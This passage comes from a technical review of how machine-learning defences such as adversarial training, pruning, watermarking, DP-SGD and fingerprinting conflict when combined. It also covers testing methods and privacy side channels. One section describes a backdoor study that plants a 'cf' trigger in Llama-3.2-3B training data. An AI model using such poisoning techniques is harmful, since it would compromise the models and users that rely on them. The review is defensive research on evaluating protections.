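Def\Con predicted that adversarial training would be compatible with pruning to remove backdoors, because adversarial training doesn't rely on a risk. But the experiments showed that the two conflict, as did those of Sharma and colleagues. None of the settings that Duddu and colleagues tried removed the conflict.

The check missed this conflict because its steps are ordered so that it looks for overriding only between defences at the same stage. Pruning probably damages weights that adversarial training had adjusted, which is a kind of overriding. Extending step 2 to later stages would have caught the conflict, but it would also have flagged fairness training followed by pruning, which counted as an alignment in the experiments.

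In the other two misses, the earlier defence harmed the later one. For example, fairness training made fingerprinting fail. Def\Con can't predict this because, when the defences act at different stages, it checks only for harm to the earlier one.

Def\Con also raised one false alarm among the eight known pairs. It predicted that DP-SGD would suppress a watermark in the training data, but that watermark consisted of slight changes to ordinary images and survived. Two methods from the same family can therefore need different labels.

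There is hardly any evidence on combinations of more than two defences. Duddu and colleagues tested six combinations of three, all predicted to be compatible, and report that they worked. The clothing results for two of the six are identical to the last decimal, although one uses fine-tuning against backdoors and the other uses pruning, so one set is probably a copying error. In another combination, the explanation error on the clothing pictures was 0.96, against 0.12 for explanations alone and 0.22 for explanations with adversarial training. That may be a second mistake or a real three-way effect, and checking only pairs of defences can't show which.

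Def\Con is useful for deciding what to test first. All five conflicts it predicted among the new pairs were real, so a team with a choice of defences could reasonably avoid pairs it predicts will conflict. But 3 of the 25 pairs it predicted to be compatible were not, so these pairs still need testing before deployment. Def\Con also does not account for accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Finding which defences are responsible

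A test of a large combination may show a loss without showing where it came from. Landseer's analysis takes one defence at a time, called the focus tool, and compares each combination that contains it with the same combination without it. Sharma and colleagues call the version without the focus tool the "prime".

Take the four-stage pipeline with pruning as the focus tool, and look at robust accuracy (all numbers invented):

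| Other defences in the pipeline | Without pruning | With pruning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier removal, adversarial training, fingerprinting | 50% | 43% | −7 |
| Outlier removal, adversarial training | 50% | 43% | −7 |
| Adversarial training, fingerprinting | 50% | 44% | −6 |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 44% | −6 |
| Outlier removal, fingerprinting | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Outlier removal | 1% | 1% | 0 |
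| Fingerprinting | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| None | 1% | 1% | 0 |

The search starts with the largest combination, where pruning causes a loss of seven points. It then removes one of the other defences at a time and checks whether the loss remains. The loss remains when either fingerprinting or outlier removal is removed, so the search continues with those two smaller combinations. Both reduce to adversarial training plus pruning. Pruning alone causes no loss, so the search stops and reports this pair as the smallest combination that shows the change.

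Sharma and colleagues call such a combination the root cause, though the search only narrows down where an engineer should look and doesn't show why the defences conflict.

To find effects of order, the analysis also links combinations that contain the same defences in a different sequence. It then sorts the interactions into three types:

- *Pairwise*: exactly two defences perform differently together than they do separately.
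- *Ordering*: the change appears only when the defences run in a particular order.
- *Global*: a defence changes the others' results whenever it is present.

These types don't clearly cover a conflict that occurs only when three particular defences are combined. In their results, Sharma and colleagues apply the "global" label to a few specific combinations of five or more defences and say that the focus tools involved show no global interference elsewhere, which doesn't fit the definition. A tester who uses these labels should list the defences involved each time.

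The published algorithm can also miss harmful combinations, because it starts from the largest ones and moves to a smaller one only if the larger one shows a change. If outlier removal cancelled the loss that pruning causes, the largest combination would show no change, and the search would never reach adversarial training plus pruning, even though that pair loses six points. A team that later dropped outlier removal would then see an unexpected loss. All the results are already available at this point, so checking every combination takes almost no extra work.

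The algorithm as printed can also miss a root cause when several metrics change, because it rules out a combination if a smaller one shows interference, even in a different metric. A pair that lowers clean accuracy could then hide a larger combination that destroys the watermark. Running the search separately for each metric avoids this.

### Choosing the baseline

Comparing a combination with its prime measures the effect of adding a defence to that particular pipeline, but it does not show whether the defences affect each other, because a defence may lower the score by the same number of points in every pipeline.

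The usual measure of an interaction in experimental design is the factorial one. If m(A,B) is a score with both defences, m(A) and m(B) are the scores with one, and m(none) is the score without either, then

interaction = m(A,B) − m(A) − m(B) + m(none)

This is the effect of A when B is present, minus the effect of A when B is absent. A result of zero means the effects are additive. In the following invented examples, A is pruning and B is adversarial training.

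| | None | A | B | A and B | Adding A to B | Adding B to A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, case 1 | 92% | 88% | 84% | 80% | −4 | −8 | 0 |
| Clean accuracy, case 2 | 92% | 88% | 84% | 74% | −10 | −14 | −6 |
| Robust accuracy | 1% | 1% | 50% | 44% | −6 | +43 | −6 |

In the first case, the comparison with the prime shows a loss of four or eight points, depending on the focus tool, although neither defence affects the other. Landseer's search would then find that each defence causes the same loss alone, which would show that the loss does not come from an interaction between them.

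In the second, more problematic case, pruning causes a loss of four points alone and ten with adversarial training. Since pruning alone already exceeds the 2% threshold, the search would report only pruning and miss the extra six points lost in the combination.

The last row shows why the choice of focus tool matters. The comparison shows a six-point loss in robust accuracy with pruning as the focus tool and a 43-point gain with adversarial training, but nearly all of that gain is the ordinary effect of adversarial training. The factorial measure is −6 whichever tool is the focus.

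It has its own drawbacks. Some metrics don't exist without the defence. For example, a model trained without differential privacy has no finite ε, so the tester has to use the success of membership inference instead. The measure can also wrongly suggest a serious conflict when both defences target the same risk. If A alone gives a robust accuracy of 40%, B alone 50%, both together 60% and neither 0%, the interaction is −30 percentage points. The combination is still better than either defence alone, and the interaction is negative only because their benefits overlap.

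A team deciding whether to add pruning to an existing pipeline should use the comparison with the prime, because it measures the change the team will see. Researchers who want to know whether two defences interfere need the factorial measure.

Language-model developers often add defences to a finished model one after another, and Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, use a baseline suited to this. They measure how much of the first defence's benefit the second one reverses. If R₀, R₁ and R₂ are the risk scores before any defence, after the first and after the second, their relative regression rate is

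(R₂ − R₁) / (R₀ − R₁)

Suppose the first defence lowers an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, and adding the second raises it to 45%. The second defence has then undone 5 of the 20 points of protection, or a quarter. This fraction is easy to interpret but unstable when the first defence achieved little. If the first defence had lowered the success rate only from 60% to 58%, a rise of one point would count as losing half the protection.

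Meng and colleagues count a conflict whenever the second defence reduces the risk it targets but the risk targeted by the first defence rises by any amount. By this rule, 57 of their 144 ordered combinations of defences and models are conflicts. In 19 of these, the second defence reversed less than 5% of the first defence's gain, and in one it reversed only 0.04%. They trained each combination only once and acknowledge that the counts don't show how often a conflict would recur with other seeds.

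### Testing the thresholds

Sharma and colleagues set a minimum size for changes to keep random noise out of the analysis. They count changes between 2% and 5% as moderate. But the 2% threshold is below the 3% variation they accept as typical when they reproduce a defence, so two runs of an identical pipeline could appear to show a moderate interaction.

Averaging several runs would reduce the problem. Landseer can rerun pipelines with different seeds and combine the results, but the study doesn't state how many seeds its reported interactions used or give intervals. For most combinations it prints only symbols for unchanged, moderate and severe. Readers can't tell how many of the moderate changes would appear again in a rerun.

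Suppose adding a defence has no effect, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.2, or about 1.7 points. The two runs will differ by more than two points about 24% of the time.

| Runs averaged on each side | Chance of passing 2 points | False alarms in 700 comparisons | Chance of passing 5 points |
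|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 167 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 4% | 29 | Almost zero |
| 5 | 0.8% | 6 | Almost zero |

Half of these false alarms would look like improvements, so a surprising benefit is as suspect as a surprising conflict. The table covers only one metric. With four independent metrics that vary this much, two-thirds of single-run comparisons would produce a false alarm on at least one.

Landseer wouldn't report all 167, because it checks smaller combinations only after flagging a larger one. But the false alarms it does report can look especially interesting. If noise alone pushes a five-defence combination over the threshold, the smaller combinations will often stay below it, and Landseer will report an interaction that needs all five defences.

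The 5% threshold is much safer at this level of noise, with about two false alarms in 700. But if the standard deviation were three points instead of 1.2, single runs would exceed even the 5% threshold 24% of the time. The 3% in the study is a tolerance, not a standard deviation, so the true standard deviation is probably lower, but the tester has to measure it.

The calculation assumes that the two runs are independent. This is reasonable when the focus tool acts before or during training, because adding it requires training a new model. A post-training defence can use the same cached model as its baseline, so the comparison is less noisy. This may partly explain why Sharma and colleagues found interference in over 95% of combinations with early-stage defences and suggest that later ones combine better. Rerunning the baselines with fresh seeds would show how much of the difference between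 early and late defences is real.

#### A threshold for each metric

One pair of thresholds can't suit every metric, because some vary far more than others. On the clothing pictures, Duddu and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.18 points for the clean accuracy of an undefended model and 0.28 points for robust accuracy after adversarial training. The attack success rate after pruning had a standard deviation of 21.3 points. A 2% threshold would miss a real one-point loss in clean accuracy, while the change in attack success rate after pruning could exceed the 5% threshold on almost every rerun.

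It is better to separate two questions that a single threshold mixes up: how large a loss matters in practice, and how many runs it takes to distinguish such a loss from noise. The practitioner decides the first. For the second, the tester can run the baseline several times, calculate the standard deviation s for each metric, and use

n = 13.3 × (s / t)²

where t is the smallest change that matters and n is the number of runs on each side that keeps false alarms to about 1%. For s = 1.2 and t = 2, this gives five runs. For pruning, with s = 21.3 and t = 5, it gives about 240, which is hardly practical.

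On the face pictures, pruning left an average attack success rate of 9% with a standard deviation of 16 points. With a spread that large, the average is usually the wrong figure to report. Scores like these arise when a defence works in most runs and fails badly in one. The number of failed runs would be more useful to a practitioner than either the average or the standard deviation.

Repeated runs reduce false alarms and also detect more real losses. With a standard deviation of 1.2, a real loss of three points exceeds the 2-point threshold 72% of the time in single runs and 91% of the time in averages of five. The factorial measure needs even more runs because it combines four noisy scores instead of two. With no real interaction, it would exceed two points about 40% of the time in single runs and about 6% of the time in averages of five.

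If running everything five times takes too much compute, the tester can run each comparison once and repeat only those that pass the threshold, with five fresh seeds on each side. The tester has to exclude the original run from the new average, because it was selected for being extreme. In the invented case, about 167 of the 700 comparisons would need repeating, and on average fewer than one false alarm would pass again in the same direction, but the procedure would find only about 65% of real three-point losses.

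### Fitting the tests to a budget

A team that already knows which defences it wants doesn't need every combination. With one defence at each of the four stages, it can start with ten of the sixteen possible subsets:

- the model without any defence;
- each of the four defences alone;
- the full pipeline;
- the full pipeline with each defence removed in turn.

For k defences in a fixed order, this takes 2k + 2 configurations instead of 2ᵏ, or 14 instead of 64 for six defences. The last group gives the prime for every defence in the full pipeline. If removing pruning raises robust accuracy, the team can run the pairs that include pruning to find the cause. If no defence harms another in the full pipeline, the team can skip the pairs. It may then miss a conflict that another defence cancels, so it should test again if it removes a defence.

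Reusing trained models reduces the amount of training here as well. The ten configurations need only four kinds of trained model, because the training set is either filtered or unfiltered and the training is either ordinary or adversarial. With five seeds, the 50 test results require only 20 training runs.

Each test should also cover risks that none of the chosen defences targets. Waheed and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training made models more vulnerable to privacy attacks. If the pipeline has no privacy defence, a tester who measures only the defences' own metrics will miss this effect. Adding a membership inference test requires more computation but no further configurations.

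## What tests of combined defences have found

Researchers who test defences together regularly find conflicts. The number depends on which defences they choose and how large a loss they accept. Most tests cover pairs of defences on small image classifiers, and some of the most carefully documented involve proof of ownership.

### Ownership methods with DP-SGD and adversarial training

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, paired three ways of proving ownership with DP-SGD and with adversarial training, which makes six pairs. The ownership methods were:

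- a backdoor watermark, made of 100 out-of-place images with random labels that the model memorises (for CIFAR-10, they used traffic signs);
- radioactive data, which carries faint, calculated changes in 10% of the training images, so that a model trained on it makes smaller errors on the changed images than on the originals;
- dataset inference, the fingerprinting method from the four-stage pipeline, which adds nothing to the data or the model.

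The experiments used ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and a four-layer network for MNIST and FMNIST, which are sets of small greyscale images of handwritten digits and clothing, respectively. Each defence had five training runs on its own and each pair had ten, which produced over 1,000 models in total.

Szyller and Asokan counted a pair of defences as conflicting if it lost more than 10 percentage points of clean or robust accuracy, or more than 30 points of watermark recovery, compared with each defence alone. The radioactive signal had to stay above 0.01, and the p-value of dataset inference below 0.001. The researchers first tested whether a score had changed and, if it had, used an equivalence test to check whether the change was within these limits.

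| Pair | Metric | Alone | Combined | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, DP-SGD | Watermark recovery | 97% | 12% | Yes |
| Watermark, adversarial training | Watermark recovery | 97% | 97% | |
| | Robust accuracy | 82% | 65% | Yes |
| Radioactive data, DP-SGD | Radioactive signal | 0.202 | 0.19 | No |
| Radioactive data, adversarial training | Radioactive signal | 0.202 | 0.003 | Yes |
| | Robust accuracy | 82% | 81% | |
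| Dataset inference, either defence | p-value | Below 10⁻³⁰ | Below 10⁻³⁰ | No |

DP-SGD destroyed the watermark because the model can learn the watermark's 100 unusual images only by memorising them, and DP-SGD limits how much the model can learn from any one image. Radioactive data survived because thousands of marked images all push the model in a few shared directions.

With DP-SGD, the owner still recovered 36% of the watermark on the digits and 30% on the clothing. These results also count as conflicts, but they leave the owner with much stronger evidence. A model guessing at random among ten classes would match at least 12 of the 100 labels about 30% of the time, so the CIFAR-10 result does not prove ownership. It would match 30 or more only about once in 40 million attempts. The owner of the clothing model could therefore still make a strong case, unless the thief had weakened the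 watermark further.

#### Which defence the watermark conflict harms

Szyller and Asokan found that the watermark survived adversarial training, which they had expected to stop the model from learning it. But robust accuracy fell by 17 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on the clothing dataset. Sharma and colleagues cite this study as evidence that adversarial training suppresses watermarks, the opposite of what it found.

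Adversarial training teaches the model to give the same answer throughout a small region around each image. Watermarking teaches it to assign arbitrary labels to 100 other images. Szyller and Asokan suspect that these goals conflict because the model represents the watermark images close to the ordinary ones, even though traffic signs look nothing like frogs or lorries. The arbitrary labels would then create pockets of wrong answers near ordinary images, and an attacker would only need to push an image into one of them.

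They did not test this explanation directly, but reducing the watermark from 100 images to 25 raised robust accuracy, as the explanation predicts. The two defences still conflicted on CIFAR-10 and the clothing images. A smaller watermark may be worth considering anyway, because the chance of a random match with 25 images was only about 10⁻¹⁸.

The 82% robust accuracy looks too high. Rice and colleagues reached about 57% on CIFAR-10 with a larger network and a smaller permitted change to each pixel. Either the attack was weak or the limit on changes used a different measure of size. Szyller and Asokan do not specify which measure their experiments used. A stronger attack might change the 17-point loss.

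#### A fingerprint that also matches innocent models

Dataset inference passed every test, but perhaps only because it can also flag models that were not stolen. Szyller and Asokan split the CIFAR-10 training images in half and trained a model on each half. Dataset inference flagged the second model as a copy of the first, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹², although the two shared no training images. Since the method can flag independent models trained on similar data as copies, a high score after adding another defence is weak evidence that the fingerprint still works.

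#### Attempts to remove the conflicts

Weakening the defences combined with watermarking helped little. With a looser privacy guarantee, watermark recovery stayed below 50% at every ε tested. On the clothing images, a smaller perturbation limit in adversarial training removed the conflict with the watermark, but protected the model only against smaller attacks.

When Szyller and Asokan applied DP-SGD only to the ordinary images and trained normally on the watermark images, watermark recovery rose to 97% on the digits, 99% on the clothing and 67% on CIFAR-10. They question whether the resulting model still counts as private. The guarantee for the ordinary images should hold, because the watermark images need no privacy and training steps that use only those images cannot reveal anything new about the others.

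The same approach did not work for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, and watermark recovery fell to 90%. The radioactive signal stayed close to zero. Radioactive marks resemble adversarial examples, and adversarial training replaces every training image with an adversarial one.

### Overfitting and memorisation as a common cause

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, offer a more general explanation for the side effects of defences. (SoK stands for systematisation of knowledge, a type of survey paper in security research.) They conjecture that most side effects come from overfitting or memorisation. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Memorisation concerns a single training record:

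memorisation = Pr(correct on the record, if trained with it) − Pr(correct on the record, if trained without it)

A model trained on a given CIFAR-10 watermark image predicts its assigned label with a probability of about 97%. For a model trained without that image, the probability should be about 10%, because the other watermark images have random labels and give no clue to this one. Memorisation is the difference between the two, about 0.87. Under DP-SGD it falls to about 0.02, and the watermark disappears.

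A defence that increases memorisation, reduces it or depends on it changes the model's exposure to any other risk that involves memorisation. For example, adversarial training makes membership inference easier. Larger models also tend to memorise more, as do models trained on data with many rare classes, while more training data reduces overfitting. So a practitioner with an unusual dataset has reason to expect side effects different from those in a published test.

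Duddu and colleagues fitted published interactions into this framework, then used it to predict two untested interactions and confirmed both in experiments. The two predictions are the better evidence, since it is easier to fit an explanation to known results. But two is very few for a theory that covers so many defences and risks.

The theory was also designed to explain how one defence affects other risks, so it may not explain every conflict between two defences. It fits the conflict between the watermark and DP-SGD well, but it fits the loss of radioactive marks less well, because the similarity between those marks and adversarial examples is enough to explain that loss.

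An apparent side effect of a defence can also result from a badly trained model. Waheed and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may make a model easier to steal. Their most striking figure comes from LFW, a collection of face photographs, where the stolen copy agreed with the defended model on 99.7% of photographs. But the defended model was only 66% accurate, down from 83% without the defence. A model that gives the same answer for nearly every face would produce figures like these and would be easy to copy. On CIFAR-10, agreement showed no steady trend, at 84% for the smallest perturbation limit, 79% for the middle two and 87% for the largest.

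### DP-SGD against a backdoor in a language model

Waheed and colleagues' poisoning test on Llama-3.2-3B also shows the contrast between 100 separate marks and thousands of similar ones. They inserted the letters "cf" at a random position in some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave those sentences a fixed label. They trained the model with DP-SGD, which is not designed to stop backdoors, at ε = 8 and at ε = 1, the strict setting used in the earlier comparison with ONION.

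| Poisoned sentences | Attack success, ε = 1 | Attack success, ε = 8 | Clean accuracy, ε = 1 | Clean accuracy, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 90.1% | 94.2% |
| 673 | 50.2% | 54.7% | 89.5% | 94.1% |
| 3,367 | 98.6% | 97.3% | 88.1% | 93.8% |

Without DP-SGD, the attack success rate with 67 poisoned sentences was 98.9%. Clean accuracy with neither poison nor defence was 95.8%.

The number of poisoned sentences mattered far more than ε. With 67 poisoned sentences, the looser setting stopped nearly as many attacks as the strict one and reduced accuracy much less. Neither setting had any real effect against 3,367, because limiting each sentence's influence does not stop thousands of sentences that share a trigger and a label.

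Waheed and colleagues relate this to a theoretical bound on poisoning. To cut the cost of an attack by a factor of τ, the attacker has to change at least

(1/ε) × ln τ

records. At ε = 1, cutting the cost 50-fold takes at least four records, and at ε = 8 a single record could be enough. The bound correctly predicts that protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows, but it is far too loose to guarantee the 2.0% with 67 sentences. That protection is an experimental result and may not hold for another model or a different trigger.

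Earlier studies that Waheed and colleagues cite reached different conclusions. In one, private training made models more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary training did. In another, the benefit came from clipping alone, at settings too loose to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. Those studies used simpler or smaller models.

A test at a single poisoning level can make DP-SGD look either excellent or useless, so a tester should vary the attack's strength until the defence fails and report the level at which it fails. Waheed and colleagues tested ONION and DP-SGD separately, so their results do not show how the two would work together.

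### Fifteen pairs on CIFAR-10

Sharma and colleagues compared their results for 15 pairs of defences with those of five earlier studies. Eight of the pairs conflicted. The table lists these conflicts and how many earlier studies agree or disagree with each.

| Conflicting pair | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, pruning | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training, watermarking | 2 | 0 |
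| Watermarking, pruning | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training, differential privacy | 2 | 0 |
| DP-SGD, post-training robustness method | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training, fingerprinting | 1 | 2 |
| DP-SGD, fingerprinting | 0 | 2 |
| Adversarial training, explanations | 0 | 1 |

The seven compatible pairs were pruning with fingerprinting, explanations or DP-SGD; explanations with fingerprinting, watermarking or DP-SGD; and outlier removal with DP-SGD. All seven match an earlier study. In total, 13 of the 15 pairs match at least one earlier study, made up of six conflicts and seven compatible pairs. (The text of the study instead counts eight and seven confirmations, which does not fit its own table.)

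The seven compatible pairs are less encouraging than they look. Five include fingerprinting or an explanation method, which only reads the finished model and so cannot damage the other defence. Only its own score can fall. In the other two pairs, both defences change the data or the model, but each pair includes DP-SGD at the very loose setting of ε = 50.

Some of the agreement between studies is also limited. Sharma and colleagues and Szyller and Asokan both found that watermarking conflicts with adversarial training, but they disagree about which defence is harmed. They also used different watermarks. Sharma and colleagues put a shared five-by-five-pixel pattern on 10% of the training images, whereas Szyller and Asokan used 100 unrelated pictures. When pairing adversarial training with differential privacy, Sharma and colleagues list DP-SGD as a deployment defence without explaining how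 a training method would act at that stage.

### The three contradictions

In each of the three contradictions, the Purdue team found a conflict and earlier researchers did not.

#### Adversarial training and fingerprinting

Sharma and colleagues used dataset inference, as Szyller and Asokan did, but a different form of adversarial training, which they suggest is one reason for the different results. They also object that Szyller and Asokan give a score for the fingerprint but none for robust accuracy. The missing score can't explain much, because fingerprinting leaves the model, and therefore its robust accuracy, unchanged. The other conflicting study, on Def\Con, only predicted the result for this pair.

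How each team defined a conflict may matter more. Szyller and Asokan accepted any p-value below 0.001, so a fingerprint could weaken from a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ and still pass. The Purdue team counts even a moderate drop in its confidence score as a conflict. Both results may therefore be correct, but readers cannot check because the Purdue team does not publish the scores for this pair.

However, a 2019 study of a different fingerprinting method, also on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20, found a conflict between the two defences. Waheed and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper led by Szyller in which fingerprints based on class boundaries failed under adversarial training. A practitioner who needs both defences should assume that the fingerprint may fail until tests on their own model show otherwise.

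#### DP-SGD and fingerprinting

Szyller and Asokan measured the effect of DP-SGD by classification accuracy, whereas Sharma and colleagues measured it by the success of membership inference. A model can lose accuracy without leaking more about its training data, and vice versa. Fingerprinting does not change the model, so adding it to DP-SGD should change neither measure, and any real conflict between the two defences must appear in the fingerprint's own score.

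The privacy settings make the contradiction harder to explain. Szyller and Asokan found no conflict at ε = 3, while the Purdue team found one at ε = 50, where DP-SGD adds much less noise. If the noise damaged the fingerprint, more noise should do more damage. Sharma and colleagues also say it is unclear which network Szyller and Asokan used with which dataset, but the earlier paper specifies ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. This pair of defences needs a new test that reports the fingerprint score with and without DP-SGD at several values of ε.

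#### Adversarial training and explanations

The experiments for Def\Con used the explanation method DeepLift on images of clothing and faces, with a two-layer network. The Purdue team used another explanation method, DeepSHAP, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20. Because the methods, data and networks all differed, the results don't have to agree.

They may even agree about the effect. Adversarial training also made explanations worse in the Def\Con experiments, where it raised the average explanation error on the clothing pictures from 0.12 to 0.22. The Purdue study confusingly calls its metric "explanation error" but marks higher values as better.

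### Effects of stage and order

Sharma and colleagues also found that whether two families of defence conflict can depend on the pipeline stage at which they are applied. Adversarial training conflicts with pruning after training but not with outlier removal before training. Fingerprinting conflicts with adversarial training but not with a robustness method applied to the finished model.

The defences in these comparisons differ in technique as well as stage. Outlier removal deletes training images, while pruning deletes neurons. The post-training robustness method, from 2017, uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal images, and shares little with adversarial training except its aim. The results help in choosing between these methods, but do not show that defences applied at later stages generally combine better.

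Some of the reported improvements are also doubtful, such as the claim that outlier removal and adversarial training improve each other's scores by more than 5%. The outlier detector runs before training starts, so adversarial training cannot make it better at finding outliers. The team may have compared each score with that of a pipeline that lacked the relevant defence, in which case the gains are just the effect of each defence alone.

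Adding fingerprinting to a pipeline with five other defences reportedly raises robust accuracy by more than 5%. Fingerprinting does not alter the model, so the increase more likely comes from a different training run or a measurement error.

The results on order are easier to believe. The team ran outlier removal and watermarking before training, in both orders. The order made no difference when these were the only two defences. When pruning or adversarial training followed, watermark recovery was more than 5% better if outlier removal came first. This is probably because an outlier detector that runs second deletes some of the watermarked images. Enough remain for the model to learn the watermark, but it is weaker and less able to survive another defence. In one of these cases, the outlier score was moderately worse when outlier removal came first.

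All the Purdue results come from a preprint that tested one small network on one dataset. The privacy results are the least transferable, because six of the 15 pairs include differential privacy, all at ε = 50. A practitioner who needs ε = 3 would have to add much more noise, so the three compatible pairs among these six need retesting at that setting.

### Order in language models

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of changes to finished language models. Most of the work used Llama-3 8B, with two other models as a check. The ten methods fall into three groups:

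- Knowledge editing corrects individual facts.
- Unlearning removes unwanted knowledge, in this case about biological and cyber weapons.
- Compression makes a model cheaper to run, by setting some weights to zero (pruning) or storing them with fewer bits (quantisation).

Only unlearning is clearly a defence in the sense used here. But nearly every deployed language model is compressed, so it matters whether a defence still works afterwards.

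Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied each pair in both orders and defined two measures. For a given score between 0 and 1, *order sensitivity* is

|score with A then B − score with B then A|

and *order-free error* is the distance from a perfect score when the order does not matter. For methods with an adjustable strength, such as the share of weights set to zero, they add up the result over a range of settings.

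In an invented example, 80% of edits survive if the team compresses the model first, and 50% survive if it edits first. The order sensitivity is 0.3. The order-free error is either 0.2 or 0.5, because the paper's text describes it in terms of the better order, while the printed formula uses the worse one. Anyone comparing results with the paper's would need to check the code to see which one it uses.

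In the editing experiments, each result is an average over ten batches of 50 edits. Stronger compression destroyed more of the edits. The better order depended on the method:

| Compression method | Better order for edits |
|---|---|
| Pruning | Usually compress, then edit |
| GPTQ (quantisation) | Edit, then compress |
| AWQ (quantisation) | Compress, then edit |

GPTQ and AWQ do the same job at the same point in a pipeline, but they need opposite orders, so a general rule such as "compress last" would be wrong for one of them.

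The two orders also differ in how many times the model is compressed. Most compression methods require decompressing the model before editing it, so in the "compress, then edit" order, Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed it again after the edit. For pruning, this sequence may help because the edit adapts to the weights that will remain, and the second round of pruning then removes little that the edit depends on.

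Compression also made unlearning less effective. The unlearning test has 3,260 four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biological and cyber knowledge, so a model that has forgotten all of it should score about 25%. A model ruined by compression would score about the same, so a general test is needed to distinguish the two. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

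A good MMLU score does not show that a model's edits or unlearning have survived. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that general performance is a poor guide to whether two methods combine well. A team that compresses a model after unlearning should therefore repeat the hazardous-knowledge test, even if the model seems as capable as before.

### Findings from more than one group

Much of this research comes from overlapping teams. Asokan co-wrote the ownership study, the survey on memorisation and Def\Con. Szyller and Duddu also worked on AMULET. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent papers, so results from other groups, such as Purdue, carry extra weight.

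| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training conflicts with pruning | Def\Con experiments and Purdue, with different pruning methods and datasets |
| Backdoor removal after training harms a watermark | Def\Con experiments and Purdue |
| Watermarking conflicts with adversarial training | Szyller and Asokan, Def\Con experiments and Purdue, with disagreement about which one suffers |
| The order of the steps can change the result | Purdue for images, Kolbeinsson and colleagues for language models |
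| DP-SGD suppresses a few unusual records but not thousands of similar ones | Szyller and Asokan for images, Waheed and colleagues for text (overlapping teams) |
| Adversarial training erases radioactive data | Szyller and Asokan only |
| Outlier removal should come before watermarking | Purdue only |
| DP-SGD conflicts with fingerprinting | Purdue only, contradicted by Szyller and Asokan |

The share of conflicts is hard to compare across studies. Szyller and Asokan found conflicts in three of six pairs, the Purdue team in eight of 15, and Meng and colleagues in 57 of 144 ordered combinations in their language-model tests. But Szyller and Asokan allowed losses of 10 or 30 points, Sharma and colleagues only 2%, and Meng and colleagues none at all. Each team also picked its own defences, often because it expected them to clash. Practitioners therefore can't use any of these figures as the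 probability that two of their own defences will conflict.

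## Testing the whole pipeline

A team may pick only defences that were compatible in earlier tests. Before the model goes into service, someone will probably also remove duplicates from the training data, compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, fine-tune it on newer data and filter its outputs. Any of these steps can change what a defence does, but a table of compatible defences leaves them out.

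Tests of combined defences also depend on known attacks. Sharma and colleagues assume that combining threats creates no class of attack beyond those the combined defences already address. Some assumption like this is hard to avoid, because testers can only run attacks that someone has thought of. But privacy research has produced counterexamples to this assumption. Privacy is also the area where mathematicians can prove that some combinations are safe, which makes it easier to see what goes wrong in the others.

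### Adding up privacy guarantees

If one step satisfies differential privacy with ε₁ and δ₁, and another step on the same records satisfies it with ε₂ and δ₂, then the two together satisfy it with

ε = ε₁ + ε₂ and δ = δ₁ + δ₂

This rule is called basic composition. If we ignore δ, it follows from the definition. Changing one record can change the probability of any result of the first step by a factor of at most e^ε₁, and that of any result of the second by a factor of at most e^ε₂. The probability of getting both results can therefore change by a factor of at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂, which is e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

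For example, a team might calculate the average pixel value of its training images with enough noise to give ε = 1, use that average to normalise the images, and then train with DP-SGD at ε = 3. The total ε is at most 4, so the factor e^ε rises from about 20 for the training alone to about 55. If each step has a δ of 10⁻⁵, the total δ is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵. More detailed accounting often gives a lower total.

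A step that works only on the finished model, without going back to the private records, adds nothing to ε. This makes it possible to sort ordinary pipeline steps by their effect on the guarantee:

| Step | Uses the private records? | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the finished model's weights to 8 bits | No | None |
| Pruning with public images | No | None |
| Fine-tuning on the same records with DP-SGD, ε = 1 | Yes, with noise | Adds 1 to ε |
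| Fine-tuning on the same records without noise | Yes | Guarantee lost |
| Removing duplicates or outliers before training | Yes, without noise | Stated ε does not cover the collected data |
| Blocking outputs that match the training data | Yes, without noise | Guarantee lost for the whole system |

### Privacy leaks from ordinary steps

The last two rows describe what Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues call side channels in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023). These are leaks through the components around a model, and an attacker could not get the leaked information from the model alone.

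Deduplication can weaken a privacy guarantee, even though people use it to protect privacy. DP-SGD's guarantee applies to two training sets that differ in one record. But deduplication happens before training and compares records with one another, so one person's record can affect whether many others are kept. An attacker who can contribute data can exploit this by adding records that all resemble the target's. In the experiment, a difference of one record before deduplication became a difference of 256 records afterwards. The guaranteed ε for a group of 256 records is 256 times as large, which is too large to guarantee any privacy in practice.

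Debenedetti and colleagues trained 128 models on CIFAR-10 in this way and used an attack to estimate a lower limit for the real ε:

| Stated ε | Estimated real ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 7.5 |
| 1.5 | At least 17 |
| 3 | At least 22 |

The exact figures should be read with some caution. If half the models had the target record and half did not, counting a perfect attack's successes could demonstrate an ε of only about 3. The higher values probably also depend on assumptions about how the attack's scores are distributed. Still, an ε of 3 would refute a stated ε of 1.

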